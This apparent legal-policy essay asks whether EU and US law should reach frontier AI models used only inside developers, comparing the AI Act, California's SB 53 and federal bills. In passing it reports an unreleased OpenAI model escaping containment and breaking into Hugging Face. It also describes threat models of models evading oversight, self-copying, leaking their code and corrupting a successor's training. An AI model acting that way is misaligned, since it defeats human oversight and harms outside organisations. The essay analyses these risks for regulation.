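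Containment is also less reliable for AI. A steam steriliser kills bacteria whether or not anyone understands their genes, and bacteria do not search for weaknesses in their containment, whereas OpenAI's models found their own way out. Software also has less definite boundaries than an organism. As Kwon and Casper point out, an internal AI system may call on other systems, change the code they depend on and start new training runs, so it can be difficult to say what the authority should inspect.

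In a factory that grows modified bacteria at containment levels 2 to 4, the operator must use a validated method to kill the organisms in the culture fluid before removing the fluid from the closed system. The operator can then extract an enzyme and sell it. An AI developer similarly wants to take code that its internal model produces out of the contained system and run it elsewhere, but it has no equally dependable way to make sure the code is harmless.

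Wang and colleagues use EU law on modified organisms as a warning, though they discuss crops, not laboratories. Because the law targeted crops made with recombinant DNA, seed producers turned to mutagenesis, which uses chemicals or radiation to cause random mutations. Mutagenesis produced similar commercial traits and, in their view, comparable or even greater risks. The legislature exempted certain techniques from the 2001 directive because of their long safety record. The contained-use directive also excludes mutagenesis, provided the work does not involve recombinant DNA.

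If a rule for AI research applied only above a certain amount of training compute, developers could respond in the same way, by looking for ways to reach dangerous capabilities with less. Wang and colleagues would generally regulate uses and consequences instead. They accept technical triggers as a last resort if the risk is severe, plausible and inherent in the technology, other rules are impractical, and the benefits outweigh the harms. Dangerous internal research could meet these conditions, since a rule about customers' uses does not cover a model that has no customers.

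## California's law on internal use and the US proposals

California's *SB 53*, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to companies that train very large AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. Several of its duties concern models that only the company's own staff use.

### A law about developers

SB 53 defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts to train such a model, even if it never supplies the model to anyone. The main duties on internal use apply to "large" frontier developers, which, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

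SB 53 applies once a company has started a large enough training run, so an authority doesn't have to establish when development ended. It also doesn't matter where an engineer logs in or whether the company's own use of the system counts as supply. Under the AI Act, the duties of the company with offices in San Francisco and Dublin may depend on both.

The revenue test suits internal use less well. A company that is funded by investors, trains a very large model and sells nothing would still be a frontier developer, but with no revenue it would not have to send the state anything about the risks of using its model internally.

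### Assessments, reports and penalties

A large frontier developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The framework must cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The company must also review its assessments when it decides whether to release a model or "use it extensively internally", as Kwon and Casper explain in their comparison of frontier AI rules.

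Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing, the company sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. This covers only assessments that have been done, and the law largely lets the company decide in its own framework how often and how thoroughly to assess the risk.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days and say whether it involved internal use. They have 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who work on these risks and report concerns, which matters for internal models because outsiders are unlikely to notice a problem.

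The attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, including when a company fails to follow its own framework. The maximum fine for breaching the AI Act's duties on models is much higher, at least €15 million.

SB 53 does not require a company to obtain approval before using a model, whereas a laboratory in the EU needs approval before it modifies a dangerous virus. The company sends the state summaries, not test results, and must publish a report on a model only when it releases that model to others. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach as letting companies design their own safeguards while government bodies check their claims. The checking is still the weaker part. California has since passed laws to certify independent AI auditors, but the full registry does not have to operate until 1 January 2029, according to de Boer's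 *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*.

The law is also limited by its reporting threshold. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state concluded OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 did not meet that threshold. This is probably because losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer can count without any injury, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, thinks Governor Newsom should have signed his earlier, broader bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it.

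So SB 53 may have covered OpenAI's unreleased prototype without requiring the company to report its escape. If OpenAI trained the prototype with more than 10^26 operations, the company's framework had to address the risk that such a model would circumvent oversight. OpenAI would have had to tell the state about its assessment of that risk, but not that the prototype had actually circumvented oversight.

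### Three gaps

In January 2026, Kwon and Casper identified three gaps that can let internal models escape oversight. A law's scope may be unclear, its assessments may assume a product that stays the same, and regulators may not know which models exist. Their comparison includes the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 and Congress has not passed. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, the bill would require developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations to give code, training data and weights to a federal testing programme on request. Anyone who deployed such a system without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

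| Gap | EU AI Act and code of practice | SB 53 | Risk Evaluation Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Covers own use of systems, but models only indirectly | Names internal use but does not define "extensively" | Covers developers, but bans only non-compliant release outside the company |
| Changing systems | Reassessment after material changes, which the provider identifies | Quarterly summaries, plus triggers that the developer writes | Annual updates to Congress, with deployment treated as one event |
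| Information | Detailed model report only on release | Summaries only, with no register of developers | Full access on request, if officials know whom to ask |

Kwon and Casper probably overstate how much internal use the EU's Act covers. They rely on Pistillo's argument that recital 97 brings most internal models under the Act, and a court may not accept a recital as grounds for that. Under the federal bill, a company that used a model only to automate its own research would arguably have to join the testing programme. But the ban on deployment that enforces participation would never apply to it, because the bill defines deployment as giving access outside the developer's custody.

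Officials need to know that a company has a model covered by the law before they can demand documents, but those documents may be their only way to find out. New York's RAISE Act, which is otherwise close to SB 53, reduces this problem by requiring large developers to register before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state. The register lists the companies but not the models they use internally.

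### What a threshold of 10^26 misses

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 10^26 operations. According to the forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the figure includes reinforcement learning, so it is comparable with SB 53's threshold.

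Anthropic probably remains a frontier developer, because one sufficiently large model is enough to qualify. The word "most" allows for exceptions, and a commenter on the forum post guesses that these include the company's Mythos and Fable models. But SB 53 requires a covered developer to assess only its *frontier models*. If Anthropic used a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations to design its successor, the law would not require an assessment of that use, however capable the model was.

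The San Francisco company's coding model is in the same position. Training it took 3 × 10^25 operations, less than a third of California's threshold of 10^26. The 7,800 chips that trained it in 90 days would need 300 days to reach that threshold. If only staff in San Francisco use the model and the code stays in the US, the model falls outside the AI Act because of where they use it, and outside SB 53 because its training compute is below the threshold.

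The EU's threshold of 10^25 would cover this model if the company released it in the EU. It would probably also cover many of the Claude models that Kaplan describes, although he says many used "considerably less" than 10^26 and gives no individual figures. A model avoids the EU's presumption of systemic risk only if it used less than a tenth of California's figure, and even then the Commission can designate it as posing systemic risk. To cover a model below California's threshold, the Legislature would have to change the law's definition. The state's Department of Technology is due to advise the Legislature on the law's scope from 2027, according to a California Legislature analysis.

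A lower threshold also loses its effect as training becomes more efficient, but it takes longer. The same commenter estimates that new methods in 2026 made each operation about three times as effective. Suppose a dangerous capability first takes 3 × 10^26 operations. One threefold improvement reduces that to 10^26, which is no longer above California's threshold. Two more reduce it to 1.1 × 10^25, just above the EU's threshold, and a fourth brings it below. Dividing the threshold by ten therefore offsets about two such improvements.

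One alternative is to measure the results of training instead of the resources it uses. Kaplan discusses a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for companies to set limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. More efficient training would not help a company stay under such a limit. But pretraining loss does not reflect the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a law that relied on it alone could miss gains that matter for AI research.

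A law about developers could also base coverage on the whole company's spending. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on computing power and related infrastructure at almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. A company spending at that rate could not avoid coverage by keeping each training run small. But the law would have to separate spending on research from spending on serving customers, or it would cover companies that mostly run models for others.

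### Federal proposals that reach development

In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) count three serious frontier AI proposals in Congress as of 4 December. None is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

The US proposals differ in how much they regulate what happens inside companies. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a company to get a licence before releasing an advanced model, so this requirement depends on release, as most of the EU's AI Act does. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months. Its sponsors also promise incident reporting, civil penalties and emergency powers, and say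 that states could adopt stronger rules (Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

On-site evaluators would address the information gap more directly than quarterly summaries, because they could learn that a model exists before the company writes anything about it. Anthropic plans a voluntary version, and says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it will embed outside evaluators with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. But a company can end a voluntary arrangement, and its competitors don't have to offer one.

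The third proposal, Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, is the least prescriptive. The July version would have created a public register of developers and required incident reports within 72 hours. According to the forum post *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, three of its four reporting triggers did not require harm, so it might have covered an escape like OpenAI's, which SB 53 did not cover.

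In a letter to the Senate on 16 September, a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) called for more examination of models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally". It also called for mandatory independent audits.

SB 27, a bill introduced in California on 7 December, goes further. Mowshowitz (2026), who supports the bill, writes in *RTFB* that it would make companies wait before using new models for AI research and limit the computing power they devote to that research. The bill would regulate internal use directly, but it would need a workable definition of a "new" model. Otherwise a company could avoid the delay by continually updating an old one.

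### When an internal model changes

SB 53 has a similar difficulty because a company must decide when a changed model needs a new assessment, even though it does not have to identify when the model is supplied. The company's framework must explain how it determines that a model is "substantially modified enough to require disclosures", and the company writes the criteria itself. The AI Act at least defines a substantial modification for high-risk systems, based on how a change affects compliance and intended purpose.

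Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January and then changes daily throughout February, by fine-tuning it and connecting it to new tools. By March its abilities may be very different, even though the company judged each change immaterial. The quarterly summary limits how long the state goes without an update. But a company making 20 changes a day would make 1,800 in a 90-day quarter, and the summary need not describe any of them individually.

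The undefined word "extensively" causes the same problem at the start of internal use. If ten engineers try a model in May and 2,000 depend on it by August, the company has to pick the day its use became extensive. Kwon and Casper suggest a limit on cumulative inference compute, the computing power spent running the model. That would be easy to measure, but a model with access to the right systems can do serious damage in a short run.

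They also suggest triggers based on what a system does or can reach, such as whether the company relies on its work or gives it access to sensitive infrastructure. Under such a rule, the San Francisco company would have to reassess its coding model before first letting it start training runs, even if the weights had not changed since the last assessment. It would not have to reassess after every round of fine-tuning. An inspector could check the date of the new permission in the company's access logs much more easily than a judgement that 1,800 small changes were immaterial.

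## Should internal frontier research be covered?

California's legislature accepted that an AI model can endanger the public while only its developer uses it. The EU's legislature has not taken a clear position on this. In recital 110 of the AI Act, it listed models "training other models" among the systemic risks, but it exempted research before release for the reasons in recital 25. It did not explain how to reconcile the two.

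### Harms that need no customer

Lawrence Chan of METR argued in a January 2025 essay, *AI Models Can Be Dangerous before Public Deployment*, that testing a model just before release can be too late. By then, someone may have stolen the model, an employee may have misused it, or it may have acted against its developer's wishes. Pistillo cites the essay as one of the main overviews of these threats.

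Acharya and Delaney, in *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, describe a company's unreleased models as a prime target for sophisticated attackers, including states, and think the industry's security is probably too weak to stop them. They also expect that future models could learn harmful behaviour, such as running copies of themselves on company servers without permission, leaking their own source code or corrupting the training of the next model. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face was a different kind of accident, but it confirmed that a model nobody meant to release can harm an outside organisation.

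*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix and colleagues, 2025) treats two outcomes as the most worrying. In the first, a company uses a misaligned model (one with aims its developer did not intend) for AI research, and people lose control of what the model builds. In the second, a company gains great power from its internal models without anyone outside noticing. This second outcome can happen even if every model works as intended. EU product law is poorly suited to preventing it, because a conformity assessment checks whether a product is safe, not how much power it gives its owner.

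Internal models can also have far more access than public ones. A model that does AI research may need permission to change the training or oversight of its successor, whereas a customer's chatbot cannot edit its own training code. Fewer people can notice problems in a model that only engineers use. Kwon and Casper point out that companies often fix a public model once its problems become visible. Hundreds of millions of users could see what was wrong with ChatGPT's sycophantic update, and OpenAI withdrew it within days.

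Opponents can reply that other law already covers most of these harms, and that companies that have spent heavily on a model have their own reasons to guard it. Acharya and Delaney themselves recommend more evaluations and intelligence support from the US government, which are not product rules. But criminal law and liability mostly apply after the damage is done, and a company's own losses from a stolen or escaped model may be much smaller than everyone else's.

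### How fast AI is speeding up AI research

In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) strengthened the case for coverage. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR employees spent just over eleven weeks at Anthropic. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free.

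METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. This conclusion applies to "well-specified" tasks, which software or another model can grade. METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

| Estimate | Rate of improvement compared with the earlier period |
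|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80%. If so, the main estimate implies that Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and found no bottleneck holding progress back. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, but Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

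Anthropic reports that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates from this figure that coding agents alone must have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. His estimate assumes that the new code is as good as the old and no more verbose. Some of his colleagues disagree with his modelling and conclusion.

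Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump with Mythos. The acceleration becomes clear when internal models are added. This may be the most important finding for EU law, because an authority that learns about models on release would have noticed the acceleration late.

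Anthropic chose to give METR access to those models and set the terms. The company could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

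In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's public risk report of August understated the acceleration. METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Anthropic's safety policy also has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. The company meets this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's published report that Anthropic had already met the threshold. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Anthropic had written only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold,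 in a securities filing a few days before her article.

Opponents of coverage can accept all of this and still object that faster research is not harmful in itself. It may bring better medicines as well as better hacking tools, and whatever the company sells in the EU must comply with the rules on release. METR's figures also concern benchmarks, which are increasingly saturated, and Anthropic's earlier progress may look slower than it was.

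The point about release is only partly reassuring. METR put internal models about two months ahead of public ones in early 2026. If the pace of progress has since doubled, the same gap now represents four months of progress at the old pace. A model that corrupts its successor's training could also leave a defect that tests before release would miss, particularly if the same model helped to write the tests. Still, the pace could reasonably be estimated at 1.3 or 3 times the old one, and this uncertainty is a better reason to let an authority see the evidence than to let it stop the work.

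### Freedom of science

The main argument against coverage rests on a constitutional right. Article 13 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights provides that scientific research "shall be free of constraint". Under Article 52, the EU may limit this freedom only by law, for a genuine public interest and no further than necessary, and must respect its essence. Recital 25 of the AI Act relies on the same freedom. Article 13 does not limit the freedom to universities, so a company's laboratory could invoke it too, although a court might give less protection to work on the company's next product.

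Researchers often cannot predict what an experiment will show, so an official who must approve it in advance has little to judge except the research question. This is a particular problem for safety research, which sometimes requires building a model with a dangerous flaw to find out whether training removes it. A slow permit procedure could delay the work most likely to reduce the risk. Law professor Michèle Finck already doubts that the current exemption protects researchers enough, and narrowing it would weaken that protection.

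Supporters of coverage can point out that EU biologists have needed permission for some experiments with modified micro-organisms since the 1990s, and their science has remained free in any ordinary sense. Those rules govern how a laboratory contains an organism, not which hypotheses it tests. A rule for AI could likewise govern who has access to a model and what it can connect to. The freedom of science is therefore a strong objection to a general permit requirement for AI research, but a weak one to requiring a few companies to report how they use their largest models.

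### Small laboratories, trade secrets and too few inspectors

Paperwork that a frontier company could easily handle could end a project at a small laboratory. In April 2023, LAION, a German non-profit that publishes open datasets for AI research, led an open letter to the European Parliament about the release of open-source models. The signatories warned that badly designed rules would entrench large firms, limit academic freedom and drive investment abroad. The same concern applies more strongly to a laboratory that never releases anything and has no revenue to pay a lawyer.

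The usual answer is to cover only systems above a threshold. Stix and colleagues limit their proposals to the most advanced systems. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues would generally confine reports to a company's most capable or riskiest internal model. A compute threshold set in 2024 will come to cover smaller organisations as computing power gets cheaper, but the Commission can adjust the AI Act's threshold without a new law. A high threshold mostly solves the problem of cost, but it would miss small models that turn out to be dangerous.

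Trade secrets are harder to deal with. Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This concern is partly self-interested, but supporters of coverage have reason to take it seriously. If a leak helped every competitor to automate its research, the risk they worry about would spread. The AI Act already requires authorities to keep trade secrets and source code confidential, but that requirement does not protect against theft. An authority holding the details of every frontier company's training methods would be an obvious target for the states that Acharya and Delaney have in mind. Inspectors could reduce this risk by reading the evidence on the company's premises and taking away only their conclusions.

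Covering internal frontier research would require inspectors who understand the evidence. In August 2026 the AI Office had 38 people in its AI safety team. METR's assessment of one question at one company took about 27.5 weeks of work. If the AI Office did the same every quarter for 15 companies, the upper end of the number expected when the Code of Practice was drafted, it would need 1,650 weeks of work a year. That is roughly what 38 people can do if each works 44 weeks a year, leaving no time for models already on the market.

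One review a year would occupy nine or ten people, which is demanding but possible. METR already gives the AI Office technical assistance, and outside evaluators could do more of the work if the law let the AI Office choose them and decide what they may see. Limited capacity is a reason to cover only a few companies and to start reviews early, since a team that first sees a model on the day of release has the least time to understand it.

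### Research can move

A company can escape a rule on internal use in the EU by cutting off access to the model for staff in EU offices such as Dublin. The EU might then lose research jobs and tax revenue and still face the same risk, because a dangerous model in California can affect a hospital in Lyon as easily as a model in Ireland can. This objection applies to any rule that depends on where the staff or servers are, and it is particularly strong because the EU hosts little of the largest-scale training.

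Companies would find it harder to avoid a rule that depends on sales by moving their research abroad. EU cosmetics law, for example, bars companies from selling products in the EU if they tested the ingredients on animals to meet EU requirements, wherever the tests took place. The EU could similarly require any company that sells a frontier model there to show that it contained and monitored the internal models used to build that product. Moving its engineers would not exempt a company, but it could still withhold the product from the EU. The rule also would not cover companies that sell nothing in the EU, and companies would usually produce evidence only after they had finished using the internal model.

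### Five options

The EU could respond in at least five ways, which differ in what they would take to adopt.

| Option | Who has duties | When duties start | Legal step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the law alone | Providers that release a model, and perhaps those whose EU staff use one internally | On release, or on internal use if a court accepts the recital 97 argument | None |
| Rely on the Code of Practice | Companies that sign | During development, with the full report due on release | None, or a revised Code |
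| Issue guidance that internal use is putting into service | Companies whose staff use their own system in the EU | When that use begins | Commission guidelines |
| Amend Article 2(8) for systemic risk models | Developers of the largest models | During training or when internal use begins, as the legislature chooses | An amending regulation |
| Adopt a separate law on frontier development | Whoever the law names | Possibly before training | A new regulation with its own basis in the treaties |

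Two projects show how differently these would work. A university in Kraków trains a small language model with 10^21 operations to study whether a hidden backdoor survives safety training. Eight of the chips in the earlier training example could finish the training in three days. The company with offices in San Francisco and Dublin has an unreleased model, trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, and uses it to build its successor.

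**Leaving the law alone** suits the university. Its model is probably exempt as scientific research. Even without the exemption, the model used a hundredth of the training compute at which the Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose, and studying a backdoor is not a high-risk use. Whether the law covers the company's model depends on an unsettled argument about a recital, which matters only if its Dublin staff use the model. The Commission or a court might eventually settle the argument, but a company that wants to avoid a test case can keep the model in San Francisco.

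The Code of Practice also does not affect the university, because its safety chapter covers only systemic risk models. If the company has signed, it has promised to develop or use the model further only after finding its risks acceptable. As Pistillo notes, the Code's glossary defines use to include use "by the Signatory", which plainly covers the company's own engineers. The weakness is that the full report is due only on release. A revised Code could adopt Maheshwari and colleagues' proposal that a company write a risk report whenever it starts to use a substantially more capable or riskier model internally.

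That revision would be quick and would not require legislation. But a company may refuse to sign the Code, as Meta did in 2025. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, objected that the Code went far beyond the scope of the Act. That objection would be stronger if the Code required reports on models that the Act does not cover. Existing signatories might also leave.

Guidance on "putting into service" would be easy to write for AI systems, because the Act already covers own use. The Commission took a similar approach in its guidelines on banned practices, which Pistillo quotes. They read "use" broadly, to include any moment after a system is placed on the market or put into service. The university might learn that it had put its model into service, but the scientific research exemption would still apply.

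Such guidance would confirm that the company's coding tool is covered, but that adds few duties. The important duties apply to the model. To enforce them, the Commission would also have to endorse the recital 97 argument, and the company could then challenge its decision by relying on the research exclusion in Article 3(63). Guidance cannot change that article, but companies would at least know which reading the Commission intends to enforce.

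Amending Article 2(8) so that it no longer exempts systemic risk models would not by itself create any duties. The Act would still apply only to providers that place models on the market, and its definition of a general-purpose model would still exclude models used for research. The legislature would also have to change Articles 2(1)(a), 3(3) and 3(63).

An amended article would also have to specify when it starts to apply. Pistillo finds it unclear whether the present exemption covers all the work before a model goes into use, from early experiments through pre-training to fine-tuning, or only some of it. The amended article could leave small experiments exempt and apply once a training run passes 10^25 operations. The Kraków model's training run is 10,000 times smaller than that, so nothing would change for the university.

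The company would have to assess the model's risks, secure it and report serious incidents while only its own engineers were using it. There would be little point in also making the company publish a summary of the training data or write customer documentation for a model that has no customers. If the amendment applied only to work in the EU, the company could avoid it by keeping the model in San Francisco, so the legislature would need to tie the duties to the company's EU sales as well.

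**A separate law** could name developers directly, as SB 53 does, and grade its requirements by danger, as the rules on contained use do. The AI Act was not designed to do this. The company might have to notify an authority before training and obtain consent before letting the model run unsupervised experiments on its successor. But if the law graded research by danger instead of size, it could also cover the university, since a model with a deliberate backdoor may look hazardous on a form. The legislature would need a simple notification class for such work, or an exemption for small models under controlled conditions.

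A new law would probably also take longest. The AI Act entered into force more than three years after the Commission proposed it in April 2021, whereas the amendments of July 2026 took less than eight months. If METR's estimate is right and the pace holds, three years would bring as much progress at Anthropic as six years did before. A new law would also have the weakest treaty basis for covering research with no connection to a market, although the company in San Francisco and Dublin plainly has such a connection.

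The options can be combined. The Commission could seek a revised Code now, while the legislature works on a narrow amendment, tied to sales in the EU, for the largest models. The revised Code would give the AI Office some experience of internal risk reports before the law required them. Neither change would create new duties for the university.
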